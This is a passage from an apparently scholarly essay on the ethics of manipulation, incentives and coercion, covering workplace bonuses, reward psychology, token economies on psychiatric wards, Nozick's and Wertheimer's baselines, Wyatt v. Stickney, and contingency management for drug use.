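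The philosopher Moti Gorin raises a harder challenge, since he thinks a manipulator can use good reasons. Claudia Mills defines manipulation in terms of bad reasons disguised as good ones, but she also observed that manipulators judge a reason by whether it works, not by whether it justifies anything. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) points out that these two ideas conflict, because someone who cares only about what works will use a good reason whenever it works best.

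Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true statements that you can easily check. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Everything he told you was true, and you had every reason to trust him. Gorin thinks the man was still manipulating you, and that you could reasonably say so if you read the man's journal a year later.

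In another of Gorin's examples, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming but knows she can't win on it. She asks polling experts which policies are popular, argues for those persuasively, wins, and then pushes through emissions policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies might even have been the right ones. Her voters would then have acted on good reasons, and she would still have manipulated them.

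Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". One way to apply this to Owen is to ask what he would do if Nadia's reasons changed. Suppose working nights began to make her ill, so that £2,000 was no longer worth it, but she hadn't noticed. If Owen noticed and kept offering the money because it still persuaded her, his influence would not be tracking her reasons, even though the money was still real.

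Taken literally, this would make most employers manipulators, along with every shopkeeper who cuts the price of coats without asking whether the customer needs one. Gorin's examples suggest a way to avoid that conclusion. The man with the journal appears to be giving advice for your sake, and the candidate appears to be standing for what she believes in. Owen doesn't pretend that he is offering Nadia money for her own good. They both know it is a trade, in which each side is expected to look after its own interests. If he took her aside as a mentor and told her that night work would make her career, caring only whether she believed him, he would be much closer to Gorin's liar, even if what he said happened to be true.

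Massimo Renzo (2025) instead holds that a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons to make her fall short of the reasons she has. An ordinary bonus doesn't do this, because it changes what Nadia has reason to do. If three lost nights are as bad for her as losing £1,500, a £2,000 bonus gives her good reason to stay when she would otherwise have good reason to go home.

But she may have forgotten about tax. If she pays 40 per cent on the bonus, she keeps £1,200, and the nights leave her the equivalent of £300 worse off. If Owen doesn't realise she has forgotten, she has made a mistake on her own. The money and the work are the same if he does realise, but if he then makes a point of saying "two thousand pounds" whenever the subject comes up, he is counting on her to get it wrong. Renzo could call that manipulation, and so could Robert Noggle, whose recent definition is about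 inducing mistakes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for both Gorin and Renzo, which is that "reasons" can mean several things. Nadia may care little about her health and a lot about paying off her mortgage. The bonus leads her towards what she has reason to do if her reasons depend on what she cares about, but it may lead her away from it if they depend on what is good for her. A definition based on reasons can't be used to judge Owen until someone chooses between these meanings, and people who like bonuses will probably choose differently from people who dislike them.

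### The praise and the money

Owen gave Nadia a bonus and praise, and the defence of one doesn't automatically apply to the other. She knows how much the bonus is worth, can weigh it against what she gave up by working those nights, and can refuse it next time. Praise is much harder to refuse. Once Owen has told forty people that she saved the firm, she can't undo that, and most of them will expect her to save it again.

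His speech has therefore changed an existing option, which was to decline the next emergency. Before the speech, hardly anyone would have noticed if she had declined. Now her colleagues would notice, and she may feel that she is letting people down. A cheque paid quietly into her account would not have had this effect. If Owen praised her in public because he knew this would make it harder for her to say no, he was using her colleagues to put pressure on her.

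The praise could be sincere, and Nadia may well be brilliant at rebuilding accounts. But being good at something is a poor reason to keep doing it if you hate it, and people easily slide from "I did that well" to "I ought to be the one who does it". Noggle's 1996 paper *Manipulative Actions* includes tempting and conditioning among the things that seem to be manipulation. One of its cases is the story, possibly untrue, that B. F. Skinner's students agreed to pay attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, and soon had him lecturing from the hallway. Unlike Skinner, Nadia knows what she is being paid for, but she may be just as unaware as he was of how much the admiration of a roomful of people is influencing her.

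Suppose a colleague, Tom, worked the same three nights and didn't object to doing it again, and Owen thanked him with a brief e-mail. If Owen had meant his speech to recognise good work, he should have named both Tom and Nadia. He named only Nadia, who was threatening to stop, which suggests that he wanted the speech to persuade her to continue. Nadia might reasonably feel differently about the applause if she found out about the e-mail. If she learned that Tom got no bonus, however, she would mainly conclude that she had bargained better.

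### How hard it is to refuse

Some philosophers think of manipulation mainly as pressure that falls short of coercion. Joel Feinberg ranked ways of getting people to act from most to least forceful: outright compulsion, various degrees of coercion, manipulation, persuasion, enticement and simple requests. Owen's bonus looks like enticement, which Feinberg ranks as less forceful than persuasion.

The order is plausible for typical cases, but the kind of influence does not always determine how strong it is. An employee might easily ignore a threat to take away her parking space but find it almost impossible to turn down £50,000. If manipulation is only a moderate amount of force, a bonus could become manipulative just because the employer made it ten times larger. That seems wrong, since a larger bonus also leaves Nadia better off.

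Michael Kligman and Charles Culver put more weight on the influencer's intentions. In their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, influence is manipulative when its main aim is to engineer someone's agreement by pressing on features of her motivation that the influencer thinks he can exploit, rather than to convince her in good faith that the action fits her own rational assessment of the outcome. Owen passes this test if he offers £2,000 because he thinks that sum makes the nights worth the employee's while, but not if he has noticed that she can't bear to disappoint people and arranges the applause accordingly.

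They distinguish this from coercion, which they say involves incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. This definition works for threats but gives an odd result for offers. No rational person in Nadia's position would refuse a million pounds for three nights' work, yet nobody would say that Owen had coerced her by offering it.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King discussed offers in more detail in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), a book about when patients and research subjects really agree to what is done to them. In one of their examples, a doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is best, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. They count this as manipulation, and the patient's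 position is more like Nadia's after the speech than after the bonus.

Faden and Beauchamp's general notion of manipulation includes changing the options open to someone without coercing them, so it covers the bonus, which Raz's account leaves out. But they don't think that all manipulation stops a person from choosing autonomously. They think an offer that she welcomes leaves her choice autonomous, however attractive it is, while an offer that she would rather not have received does so only if she can resist it reasonably easily.

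An irresistible offer can be harmless. Someone who has hoped for years to work abroad may be unable to refuse when she is finally offered a job there, but she hasn't lost control of her life, because she is doing what she wanted to do before the offer.

Nadia's case depends on what she meant by "never again". She may have meant that she wouldn't do it again for her normal pay, in which case she could be delighted to hear about the £2,000. Or she may have promised her children that she would be home in the evenings, and know that her debt will make her give in if Owen offers enough. She would then rather he had said nothing. Owen's words could be the same in both cases, but he could find out which it was by first asking whether she wanted to hear about extra work. If the bonus is as good a deal as he thinks, he would lose nothing by asking.

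Faden and Beauchamp judge whether an offer is resistible by how the actual person responds, not how an average employee would. That makes sense for deciding whether Nadia chose freely, but it makes Owen harder to blame, since he may know nothing about the debt. He can be responsible for an offer that overwhelms her without having tried to overwhelm her. The approach also assumes that the bonus is a genuine offer. If Owen funds it by cancelling a pay rise that everyone was due, the offer conceals a threat to withhold Nadia's own money unless she works nights.

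### Ruth Grant's three tests

The political theorist Ruth Grant (2006), in *Ethics and Incentives*, starts from the fact that people can describe an incentive as a trade or as a form of power. A trade seems ethical by its nature because both sides agree to it, but an incentive looks suspect when described as a way for one person to get another to do what he wants. Economists tend to ask only whether the exchange is voluntary. Grant also asks about its purpose and its effect on the character of the people involved.

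She developed these tests in her book *Strings Attached*. According to a review from the Cato Institute, she treats coercion, bargaining and persuasion as forms of power, and denies that any is good or bad in itself. For example, a homeowner may be right to drive out an intruder at gunpoint, while a young man may be wrong to charm a rich widow out of her money. In her longest chapter, she applies the tests to plea bargains, payments to medical research subjects, conditions on International Monetary Fund loans, and rewards for children who learn.

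Times Higher Education's *Strings Attached*, another review of the book, quotes Grant's requirement that an incentive serve "a rationally defensible purpose". Owen can easily defend offering Nadia a bonus to rescue a client whose accounts have vanished. The same bonus is harder to defend for the sixth emergency in a year if Owen could prevent these emergencies by hiring another accountant but has worked out that Nadia's bonuses are cheaper, because he would be using the money to avoid fixing his own firm.

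Her second test is whether the incentive allows for a voluntary response or rests on freely given consent. Nadia's response is voluntary if she can say no and keep her job, her usual work and her prospects. A written promise that nobody will hold a refusal against her would help, though less than seeing a colleague refuse and then get promoted. The speech to the office makes her response less voluntary than the bonus does, and her debt may make it less voluntary than Owen realises.

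The test of character is the least familiar of the three and the easiest to abuse, because people readily conclude that habits they dislike are bad for the character. But it covers something the other two miss. Nadia first stayed late because a client was in trouble and her colleagues needed help. After six bonuses, she may start to see other people's emergencies as a source of income. Grant's test also applies to Owen, who may change more than Nadia. He has learned that he can pay people to stop objecting, so he has less need to listen to their objections.

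The reviewer in Times Higher Education notices a tension in Grant's theory. Grant says that power is legitimate only if it respects everyone's dignity as a free and rational being, which sounds like Kant, but judging incentives by their purpose sounds more like judging them by results. The two can conflict. If a hospital paid exhausted nurses to work double shifts in an epidemic, its purpose would be excellent, but the pay might still wear down their ability to refuse. Grant requires an incentive to pass every test, so the good purpose couldn't make up for an involuntary response.

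Grant's questions are more useful than most definitions of manipulation for deciding whether Owen should have offered Nadia the bonus, because they also apply to honest offers. But none of the tests is about whether he manipulated her.

### Whether rewards control people

The American writer Alfie Kohn would object to Owen's bonus even if it passed all three tests. In *Punished by Rewards* (1993) he argued that rewards and punishments are both ways for someone with power to get compliance, rather than opposites, and that a person who expects a reward and doesn't get it feels much as if she had been punished. He also complained that rewards let managers ignore the causes of a problem. As long as Owen can pay Nadia to rebuild accounts, he needn't ask why the firm keeps losing them.

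Kohn thought employers should pay people well and fairly, and then stop using money as a lure. That would rule out the bonus but not a higher salary for a job that openly includes night work. Both would pay Nadia for the same nights, but with a salary Owen doesn't have to decide each month whether she has earned his generosity.

His comparison with punishment is less convincing, because Nadia loses nothing by turning down £2,000 she never had. A bonus resembles a punishment mainly once she relies on it, for instance if she takes out a bigger mortgage after the third one. Owen could make this less likely by telling her how long the bonuses will last.

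Kohn drew on the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, whose self-determination theory distinguishes two sides of a reward. A reward can be informative, because it shows someone that she has done well, and controlling, if she feels she is doing the task because someone else is making her. Deci and Ryan predicted that rewards felt as controlling would reduce intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something for its own sake, while informative ones would maintain or increase it.

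In a well-known 1973 experiment, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett chose 51 nursery school children who liked to draw with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play, with no certificates on offer. Children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with 17 per cent for those who got nothing and 18 per cent for those who were surprised. Since the surprised children had received the same certificate, drawing in order to get it seems to have reduced the first group's interest.

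In 1999 Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined 128 experiments. The usual measure was how long people continued an activity once the rewards had stopped and they were free to do something else. The figures below are differences between rewarded and unrewarded people, in standard deviations. A figure of −0.40 is a moderate fall.

| Reward | Time spent on the activity afterwards | Interest people reported |
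|---|---|---|
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |
| Unexpected tangible reward | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Tangible reward for taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Tangible reward for finishing | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Tangible reward for doing well | −0.28 | No reliable effect |

Judy Cameron and Robert Eisenberger disputed this view for years. In 1994 Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and found no general harm from rewards. The exception was a tangible reward that people expected and received just for doing the task, however well they did it. In their 1996 paper "Detrimental Effects of Reward: Reality or Myth?", Eisenberger and Cameron concluded that these effects were mostly a myth. Deci and his colleagues replied that the 1994 analysis had pooled dull and interesting tasks, which could hide the effect, because people have little intrinsic motivation to lose when a task bores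 them.

Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko separated the two kinds of task in a 2001 analysis. They too found that expected tangible rewards reduced motivation for interesting tasks when the rewards were only loosely tied to how well people did. They still found no harm, and sometimes a benefit, when the reward depended on reaching a set standard. People rewarded for dull tasks later chose to do more of them. Despite the titles of their papers, the two camps agree that praise usually helps and that promising people prizes for something they already enjoy can put them off it. They disagree about rewards for good performance, where the findings depend heavily on which comparison group a researcher chooses and how she classifies each experiment.

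The disagreement matters less for Nadia because she hates rebuilding accounts, so the bonus can't reduce her enjoyment of it. If the 2001 analysis is right about dull tasks, the money might even make her mind the work a little less, although an hour with a boring puzzle is very different from three nights without sleep.

Money could still displace her other motives. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. About 51 per cent said yes. When the researchers asked the same people again but added a generous yearly payment to each resident, only about 25 per cent said yes. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee thought the payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. It can't have reduced their enjoyment, because nobody enjoys living near nuclear waste. Some people may also have taken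 the money as a sign that the site was dangerous. Nadia stayed the first time out of loyalty. If Owen stops paying her, she may now leave at five even in a crisis, when she would once have stayed.

Eisenberger and his colleagues also questioned whether a bonus feels controlling. In 1999 they reported that people who were paid for meeting a performance standard felt more self-determined. They reasoned that someone who offers a reward is admitting that he can't just give an order, which reminds the other person that she is free to decline. This explanation fits an employee who could easily say no better than it fits Nadia, if she has a debt to pay and colleagues waiting for her to save them.

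Praise had a good average effect in the experiments, but its wording matters. In 1982 Ryan told some students that they had done well on puzzles, and others that they had done well, just as they should. The second group was less inclined to carry on with the puzzles. Owen could tell Nadia in private that her reconstruction of the accounts was accurate to the penny, which would be useful to her even if she never did it again. Telling the office that the firm can always count on her would be mostly about what she will do next time, although it sounds warmer.

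## Tokens on a psychiatric ward

Nadia could turn down Owen's bonus, go home and keep everything she already had. A patient on a locked ward is in a weaker position, because the people who reward her may also control her meals, her bed and whether she can leave.

In the early 1960s the psychologists Teodoro Ayllon and Nathan Azrin began rewarding patients on a women's ward at Anna State Hospital in Illinois. Azrin had repeated Verplanck's conversation experiment and caught students making up figures. About 45 women took part in the ward program. *The Use of Variable Ratio Reinforcement in a Token Program* (Prosser, 1974) reports that their median age was about 50 and that they had spent a median of about 16 years in hospital. Ayllon and Azrin thought these long stays had made the women apathetic and dependent, and wanted them to be more active and look after themselves.

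### Earning and spending

In a token economy, trainers give people tokens for certain behaviours, and people exchange the tokens for things they want. At Anna State, patients earned tokens for grooming themselves and for jobs such as washing dishes, serving meals and doing laundry.

To find out what the women would work for, Ayllon and Azrin used psychologist David Premack's principle that anything a person does often can serve as a reward for something she does rarely. Wexler (1974) quotes their observations in *Of Rights and Reinforcers*. Some patients hoarded belongings under their mattresses, so staff began charging tokens for the key to a locked cabinet. Others hid around the ward for privacy, so staff charged for a portable screen or a bedroom with a door. Patients who often sought out the social worker or psychologist could buy appointments. Tokens also bought walks, religious services,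 films, writing materials and a chair of one's own. A screen cost one token, a cabinet two, a half-hour pass to the grounds ten, and an escorted trip to town a hundred.

Ayllon and Azrin (1965) reported six experiments on the ward in *The measurement and reinforcement of behavior of psychotics*. In one, patients left jobs they preferred for jobs they liked less when only the less-liked jobs earned tokens. In another, patients stopped coming to work when staff handed out the tokens before the day's work began. When tokens no longer depended on doing chores around the ward, patients did almost none. Their work recovered almost at once when the tokens depended on it again.

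Another experiment abolished tokens and made everything patients had bought with them free. Ten of the 36 patients kept working, though less than before, possibly because they liked the attendants' company, and the rest stopped. Most of these women evidently did not want to do the work for its own sake and did it because it was the only way to get a walk or a locker.

The tokens had little effect on washing and dressing, which the women apparently had their own reasons to do. Eight of the 44 patients in the programme never responded to the tokens. These eight did little but eat and sleep, so Ayllon and Azrin suggested that future programmes might have to control access to food and beds.

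Prosser mentions a weakness in the experiments that the psychologist Alan Kazdin had pointed out. Staff gave the patients new instructions at each stage, so some of the rapid changes in behaviour may have been due to the instructions rather than the tokens. But instructions alone seldom keep people working for long. The tokens clearly had a strong effect, and the ethical difficulty lies in how they came to have it.

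### Paying for what was free

The cabinets and screens at Anna seem to have been new, but some patients had already been talking to the social worker and now had to pay tokens to do so.

Other hospitals went further. At Patton State Hospital in California, newcomers to the programme slept in a dormitory without curtains or bedspreads, ate with a large spoon and could not wear their own clothes. They paid one token to go to bed and one to eat a meal. When the programme began, patients told the nurses that the state was obliged to feed them. At Richmond State Hospital in Indiana, alcoholic patients who were not psychotic used to move to an open ward, with all its privileges, after about a week. Under the token system, they first had to buy their room and board and work their way up through two closed wards.

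Staff in all three hospitals could truthfully say that they were giving rewards. Wexler, a law professor, objected that to use something as a reward, a trainer has to "begin with a state of deprivation". He complained that many behaviour therapists left this out when they recommended token economies as a humane alternative to punishment.

Behaviourists could reply that an ordinary ward also rewards people. Prosser points out that patients on a typical long-stay ward got their meals, beds and cigarettes for doing little or nothing, and so learned to do little or nothing. This is a good reason to change how such a ward works, but it doesn't follow that the hospital should charge patients tokens for going to bed, just as Helen's unavoidable influence on her colleagues didn't give her permission to plan it.

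### Nozick's two baselines

The American philosopher Robert Nozick dealt with this kind of problem in his 1969 paper "Coercion". He told threats from offers by comparing them with the "normal or natural or expected course of events", using "expected" to mean both what people would predict and what morality requires.

In one of Nozick's examples, a man beats his slave every morning. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with how the man ought to treat him, which is not to beat him at all. In another, a dealer who usually sells an addict drugs for $20 says that today he will supply them only if the addict beats someone up. The dealer has no moral duty to sell drugs, but the addict could lose a supply he can normally count on. Nozick thought both proposals were threats. He suggested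 that when what is expected to happen differs from what morally ought to happen, we should judge the proposal against whichever the person receiving it prefers.

Suppose a patient on the ward named Edith dislikes scrubbing pans and enjoys an afternoon walk. By her own standards, scrubbing is worth −2 units and the walk is worth 3. The nurses announce that only patients who scrub pans may go for a walk. The values are the same as for Scott's hamper and his kisses, but Edith can't leave the building.

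| Edith's afternoon | If there were no walks before | If walks used to be free |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scheme | 0 | 3 |
| Under the scheme, she scrubs and walks | 1 | 1 |
| Under the scheme, she does neither | 0 | 0 |

Once the scheme is running, Edith scrubs the pans whether walks used to be free or unavailable, because 1 is better than 0. If there were no walks before, she has gained 1. If walks used to be free, she has lost 2, which is how bad the scrubbing is for her. In both cases the nurses' records would show more pans scrubbed and a patient who took her walk every day, so the success of a token economy at getting people to work can't show whether it made them better off.

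In intermediate cases, Edith used to get a walk on a fraction *p* of afternoons, so her average afternoon was worth 3*p*. The scheme benefits her only if 3*p* is less than 1, which means she used to go out on fewer than one afternoon in three.

Nozick also observed that a rational person would normally be willing to receive an offer but would not normally choose to be threatened. The hospital can use this as a test by asking Edith, before the scheme starts, whether she wants it. She should say yes if there had never been any walks, but no if she already had them without having to earn them, even though she will scrub the pans every day once the scheme begins.

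But the table leaves out what the hospital owes her. Perhaps it never let anyone go for a walk, although it should have. Her ordinary afternoon was then worth 0, while the afternoon she was entitled to was worth 3. Compared with her ordinary afternoon, the nurses are making her an offer, but compared with the one she was entitled to, they are threatening to keep her indoors. Nozick's suggestion makes it a threat, since Edith would prefer the afternoon with a free walk. The screens at Anna are a real example. The screens were better than hiding in a corner, but a patient who has lived on a ward for 16 years shouldn't have to earn a little privacy.

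### Wertheimer's moral baseline

Nozick's suggestion gives a strange result when someone puts a condition on a kindness. Suppose a nurse brings in home-made cake every Friday, then announces that it is only for patients who make their beds. The patients prefer the old arrangement, so by his rule she is threatening them, although she never owed anyone the cake.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer avoids this result by using only a moral baseline. In his 1987 book *Coercion*, he argues that a proposal coerces someone when she has no acceptable alternative to complying and the other party has no right to make the proposal, typically because refusing would leave her worse off than she is entitled to be. The nurse's offer of cake meets neither condition, since she may do as she likes with her cake and a patient can easily go without it. A hospital that charges tokens for beds meets both, since patients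 need beds and are entitled to them.

Wertheimer's account also has drawbacks. If coercion depends on rights, people who disagree about what a hospital owes its patients will also disagree about whether it is coercing them, even if they agree on every fact about the ward. The account also seems to imply that a judge who threatens a burglar with prison isn't coercing him, since the burglar has no right to go unpunished. Many philosophers would rather say that the judge is coercing him and is justified in doing so, just as they allow that manipulation can be justified.

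For a token economy, though, the moral baseline is more useful, because a hospital can easily manipulate a baseline set by what normally happens. It could take away everyone's walks in January, wait until spring, and then truthfully tell Edith that patients don't normally get walks. This wouldn't change the moral baseline, which depends on what patients are entitled to. Its weakness is that somebody has to say what those entitlements are.

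### What the court required

In 1972 Frank Johnson, a federal judge in Alabama, ruled in *Wyatt v. Stickney*, a case about the state's institutions for people with mental illnesses and intellectual disabilities. He held that patients whom the state had committed had a constitutional right to treatment, and that this required humane surroundings. The standards he ordered included many of the things that patients elsewhere were buying with tokens.

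Wexler pointed out the overlap in *Token and taboo* (1973), an article in the *California Law Review*.

| What patients had to earn | What *Wyatt* required for every patient |
|---|---|
| A screen (Anna) | Screens or curtains for privacy |
| A locked cabinet (Anna) | A closet or locker |
| A chair of one's own (Anna) | A chair and a bedside table |
| Religious services (Anna) | The right to attend religious services |
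| Television (Anna) | A television set in the day room |
| Meals and a bed (Patton) | Nutritionally adequate meals and a comfortable bed |
| One's own clothes (Patton) | The right to wear one's own clothes, or a choice of suitable ones |
| A place on an open ward (Richmond) | The least restrictive conditions that the purpose of commitment allows |

Patients also had a right to visitors, regular exercise and time outdoors, and the company of the other sex. The ruling restricted the work that earned tokens, too. Hospitals could no longer make patients do maintenance work, even as therapy, and had to pay the minimum wage to patients who volunteered. Wexler concluded that the law would forbid both the usual jobs and rewards.

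Wexler admitted that some of this was prediction. The Alabama hospitals don't appear to have had a token economy, so Johnson hadn't ruled on one. A hospital could still argue that charging tokens for walks was part of the treatment, and therefore among the least restrictive conditions that would work, although Wexler thought this distorted the principle. An appeal court upheld Johnson's decision in 1974, and textbooks then turned it into a rule for practitioners. Athabasca University's *Token Economies* quotes a 1997 textbook by Raymond Miltenberger, which says that the rewards must be "above and beyond the individual's needs and rights".

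The US government tried a different argument in a case about prisoners. Its START programme, in Springfield, Missouri, took privileges away from inmates and let them earn them back by good behaviour. When the inmates sued, government lawyers replied that the inmates' complaints proved the privileges were effective incentives. Wexler called this a Catch-22, because prisoners would then be entitled only to things they didn't mind losing. The government was right that people work for what they miss, but it set no baseline for what prisoners should have had to begin with, so a kidnapper could use the same argument.

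### The behaviourists' replies

Many behaviour therapists feared that *Wyatt* would protect the rights of their most apathetic patients but leave them to stagnate on the back wards. Some patients at Anna had shown no interest in anything but food and sleep, and the therapists asked what could motivate such people to get better if the hospital had to provide both unconditionally.

Their best example came from Nevada State Hospital. A severely depressed woman of 33, known as LM, was very overweight and felt worthless because of it. The worst moment of her day was undressing in front of five other women in a bare dormitory. Six months into her third stay, she and her therapist agreed that she would earn tokens for losing weight and could spend them only on renting a private room. She lost the weight for good, recovered from her depression and left the hospital. Under *Wyatt* she would have had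 a curtain from the start, and presumably less reason to diet.

LM's case supports seeking consent more than it supports using deprivation. She helped choose the plan and already wanted to lose weight, so the reward helped her do something she approved of. If she had given up, she would have gone back to the same dormitory, with the same beds and meals. But the plan worked so well partly because the dormitory was humiliating. A hospital can't justify humiliating a patient by showing how hard she will work to escape it, even if she is glad afterwards that she did.

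Wexler replied that therapists had never had to look very hard for other rewards. Even long-stay patients sometimes have unusual preferences, and some had worked for the chance to feed kittens or to have their eggs soft-boiled. Nobody has a legal right to feed kittens, so a hospital can offer this on any terms it likes, and a patient who refuses loses nothing she is owed. One therapist kept using food as a reward instead. Since he now had to feed everyone, he blended all the courses of each meal together and served the mush free, but patients still had to use tokens to get the courses separately. The mush may have met the court's nutritional requirements, but he was plainly trying to keep hunger for ordinary food as an incentive.

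Ayllon defended the token economy as a contract. He wrote in *Behavior Modification in Institutional Settings* (1975) that therapists should have a patient's informed consent and that outsiders should be able to examine the treatment throughout. A patient who takes part in his own retraining is "doing, not being done to". Treating the token economy as a contract is a large concession, because both parties to a contract must be able to withdraw.

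Wexler had already seen the difficulty with having a patient agree to earn her meals. If she can withdraw whenever she likes, she will do so the first evening she misses dinner, and the tokens will stop motivating her. If she can't withdraw, the hospital can keep food from her because of something she agreed to last month. The problem disappears when the rewards are extras, such as a soft-boiled egg, because she can keep refusing to earn them and still eat breakfast.

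Israel Goldiamond, another behaviourist, made a more ambitious reply in a long 1974 paper. He argued that therapists should build on what patients could already do and already wanted, instead of concentrating on getting rid of behaviour that other people disliked. This "constructional approach" needs less deprivation, because a therapist who teaches a patient to get what she already wants doesn't have to create a new need. Goldiamond also objected to laws that would single out behaviour modification, because hospitals that didn't use tokens also controlled patients' privileges, often without written rules. He said behaviourists had welcomed *Wyatt* itself because it gave patients a right to treatment.

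He was right that an unwritten system can be worse. A patient who loses her walk because a nurse finds her rude has less protection than one who can read on the wall how many tokens a walk requires. But this is a reason to regulate both kinds of ward.

Goldiamond measured freedom by counting a person's real alternatives and subtracting one. A patient who can get dinner only by scrubbing pans has no degrees of freedom. If she could also earn it by gardening or reading to another patient, she would have two. He thought coercion was most severe when someone had no alternatives and badly needed what was at stake. He also distinguished institutions that create the need from those that take advantage of a need people already have.

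His measure captures something that baselines miss, since having three ways to earn dinner is better than having one. But it doesn't replace baselines, because Edith should get dinner without having to earn it.

### Whether deprivation was necessary

The behaviourists' fears depended partly on whether patients could recover only by earning their food and beds. If that were true, the case for letting hospitals charge tokens for food and beds would be stronger, though not conclusive.

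Hall, Baker and Hutchinson (1977), in *A controlled evaluation of token economy procedures with chronic schizophrenic patients*, tested the effect of earning tokens separately from the rest of the programme. Six patients earned tokens, along with praise and information about how they were doing. Another six got the same praise and information but received a matching number of tokens whatever they did, and the last six stayed on their old ward. Patients who earned their tokens did better at first, but the advantage disappeared over the 15 months of the programme. Groups of six are too small to support firm conclusions, but the result fits the suggestion in Macmillan's *Institutional Care Takes a Turn for the Better* that patients in token economies may improve because staff pay them more attention.

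A larger study favoured the behaviourists. In 1977 Gordon Paul and Robert Lentz compared a programme that included a token economy with two others, for 84 long-stay patients in Illinois. More than nine in ten of the first group left hospital and stayed out for at least three months, compared with about seven in ten of those in a therapeutic community and fewer than half of those in ordinary hospital care. But the programme also taught patients a great deal, so its success doesn't show that charging for necessities caused the improvement.

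Later guidelines still support token economies, but without the deprivation. *Empirically Based Psychosocial Therapies for Schizophrenia* summarises American treatment recommendations that endorse them in long-stay care to improve hygiene and social behaviour. The article adds that patients should have basic amenities whether or not they earn tokens.

Deprivation can still return in a less obvious form. In a survey reported in *Contingency Contracts for Weight Gain of Patients with Anorexia Nervosa*, 84.2 per cent of specialists at treatment centres said they rewarded patients by lifting restrictions that kept them on the ward. The survey alone can't show whether this is an offer or a threat. A clinic may confine a patient because she is so underweight that walking around is dangerous, and let her out as the danger passes, or it may confine her so that it can use her release as a reward.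 One way to tell is to ask whether the clinic would have confined her if it had no plan to reward her.

### Rewards for clean drug tests

Azrin went on to work with people who had alcohol problems. *The Community Reinforcement Approach* describes the treatment he devised in the early 1970s as a way to make sober life more rewarding through people's families, jobs and friends. Researchers later combined it with contingency management, in which a clinic gives patients vouchers or prizes for meeting a goal it can verify, usually a urine test that is negative for a drug.

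In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues reported a trial with 40 people dependent on cocaine. They all received counselling based on Azrin's approach, and half of them, chosen at random, also earned vouchers for clean tests. In the voucher group 75 per cent completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks in the other group.

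The first clean test earned a voucher worth $2.50, and each further one in a row earned $1.25 more than the last, so the twentieth paid $26.25. Every three in a row also earned a $10 bonus. Someone who passed all 36 tests in 12 weeks would get $997.50 in vouchers. A failed or missed test earned nothing and reset the payment for the next clean one to $2.50.

That reset looks a bit like a threat, since by the twentieth test a patient has something to lose. But she knew the rule when she enrolled, and without the programme she would have had no vouchers. Even if she fails every test, she still gets the counselling. She is like Edith in the first column of the table, whose worst result is 0.

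It is less certain how long the effect lasts. In 2021, Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials and looked at drug tests up to a year after the rewards had stopped. The odds of a clean test were 22 per cent higher after contingency management than after other treatment. The difference is modest, but it goes against the common belief that people go straight back to drugs once the rewards stop.

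American clinics were slow to use the method, partly because of federal rules against giving patients inducements. California became the first state to cover it through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Its programme began in 2023 and has federal approval until the end of 2026. It offers people who use stimulants such as methamphetamine up to $599 a year in gift cards. By early 2025 Washington, Montana, Delaware and Hawaii also had federal approval. In January 2025 the federal agency for substance abuse and mental health raised the limit on rewards funded by its grants from $75 to $750 per patient a year, much closer to the amount researchers had found effective.

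Most people who enrol are probably like the reluctant Daniel. They want the drug but wish they didn't, and the vouchers help them do what they already approve of. A few may come only for the gift cards, which is no worse than taking a job for the money.

Enrolment can be voluntary in name only. A man who joins because a judge will otherwise send him to prison is there because of that threat, even though he may like the vouchers. The reward can also raise the baseline problem again. Some methadone clinics have rewarded clean tests by letting patients take doses home, so that they needn't come in every day. Since 2024, federal rules have allowed many more patients to take doses home. A clinic that holds back doses it could safely send home, in order to use them as rewards, is doing what Anna State did with the screens.

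Paying psychiatric patients to accept medication is harder to judge. *Ethical acceptability of offering financial incentives for taking antipsychotic depot medication* discusses a 12-month trial in which patients were paid to take long-acting antipsychotic injections. The payments worked, but about 30 per cent of the patients thought that being offered money would make people feel forced or dependent. The article argues that the trial was not coercive, because patients could refuse both the drug and the money without further consequences. It also raises the concern that €1,000 an injection might make patients feel coerced, since many of them are poor.

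A baseline theory supports the first point but not the second, because a patient who refuses €1,000 is no worse off than before. Such an offer can still be wrong because it takes advantage of her poverty to get her to accept side effects she has good reason to avoid. In Goldiamond's terms, the researchers would be using a need they had not created. That may be exploitation, and a doctor should worry about it, but it differs from taking away her money and making her earn it back.

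### When coercion is the better word

The Patton patients knew what they had to do, what it would earn them and what would happen if they didn't do it. Definitions of manipulation based on secrecy or mistakes therefore don't explain what was wrong. Neither do most definitions based on bypassing reason, since a hungry person who scrubs a pan to get a meal is reasoning well. The patient's complaint is that the hospital threatened to withhold something she was owed and could not do without. That is coercion, and calling it manipulation makes it sound milder than it was.

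People can comply with a token scheme while privately rejecting it. The Macmillan chapter describes a man who believed he was the United States government. Staff rewarded him for calling himself John, and he began to do so, which looked like progress. He said he did it because he needed cigarettes, and that he still had laws to change. Whether or not it was acceptable to use cigarettes this way, the staff had not manipulated him into a new opinion of himself, though his compliance may have misled them.

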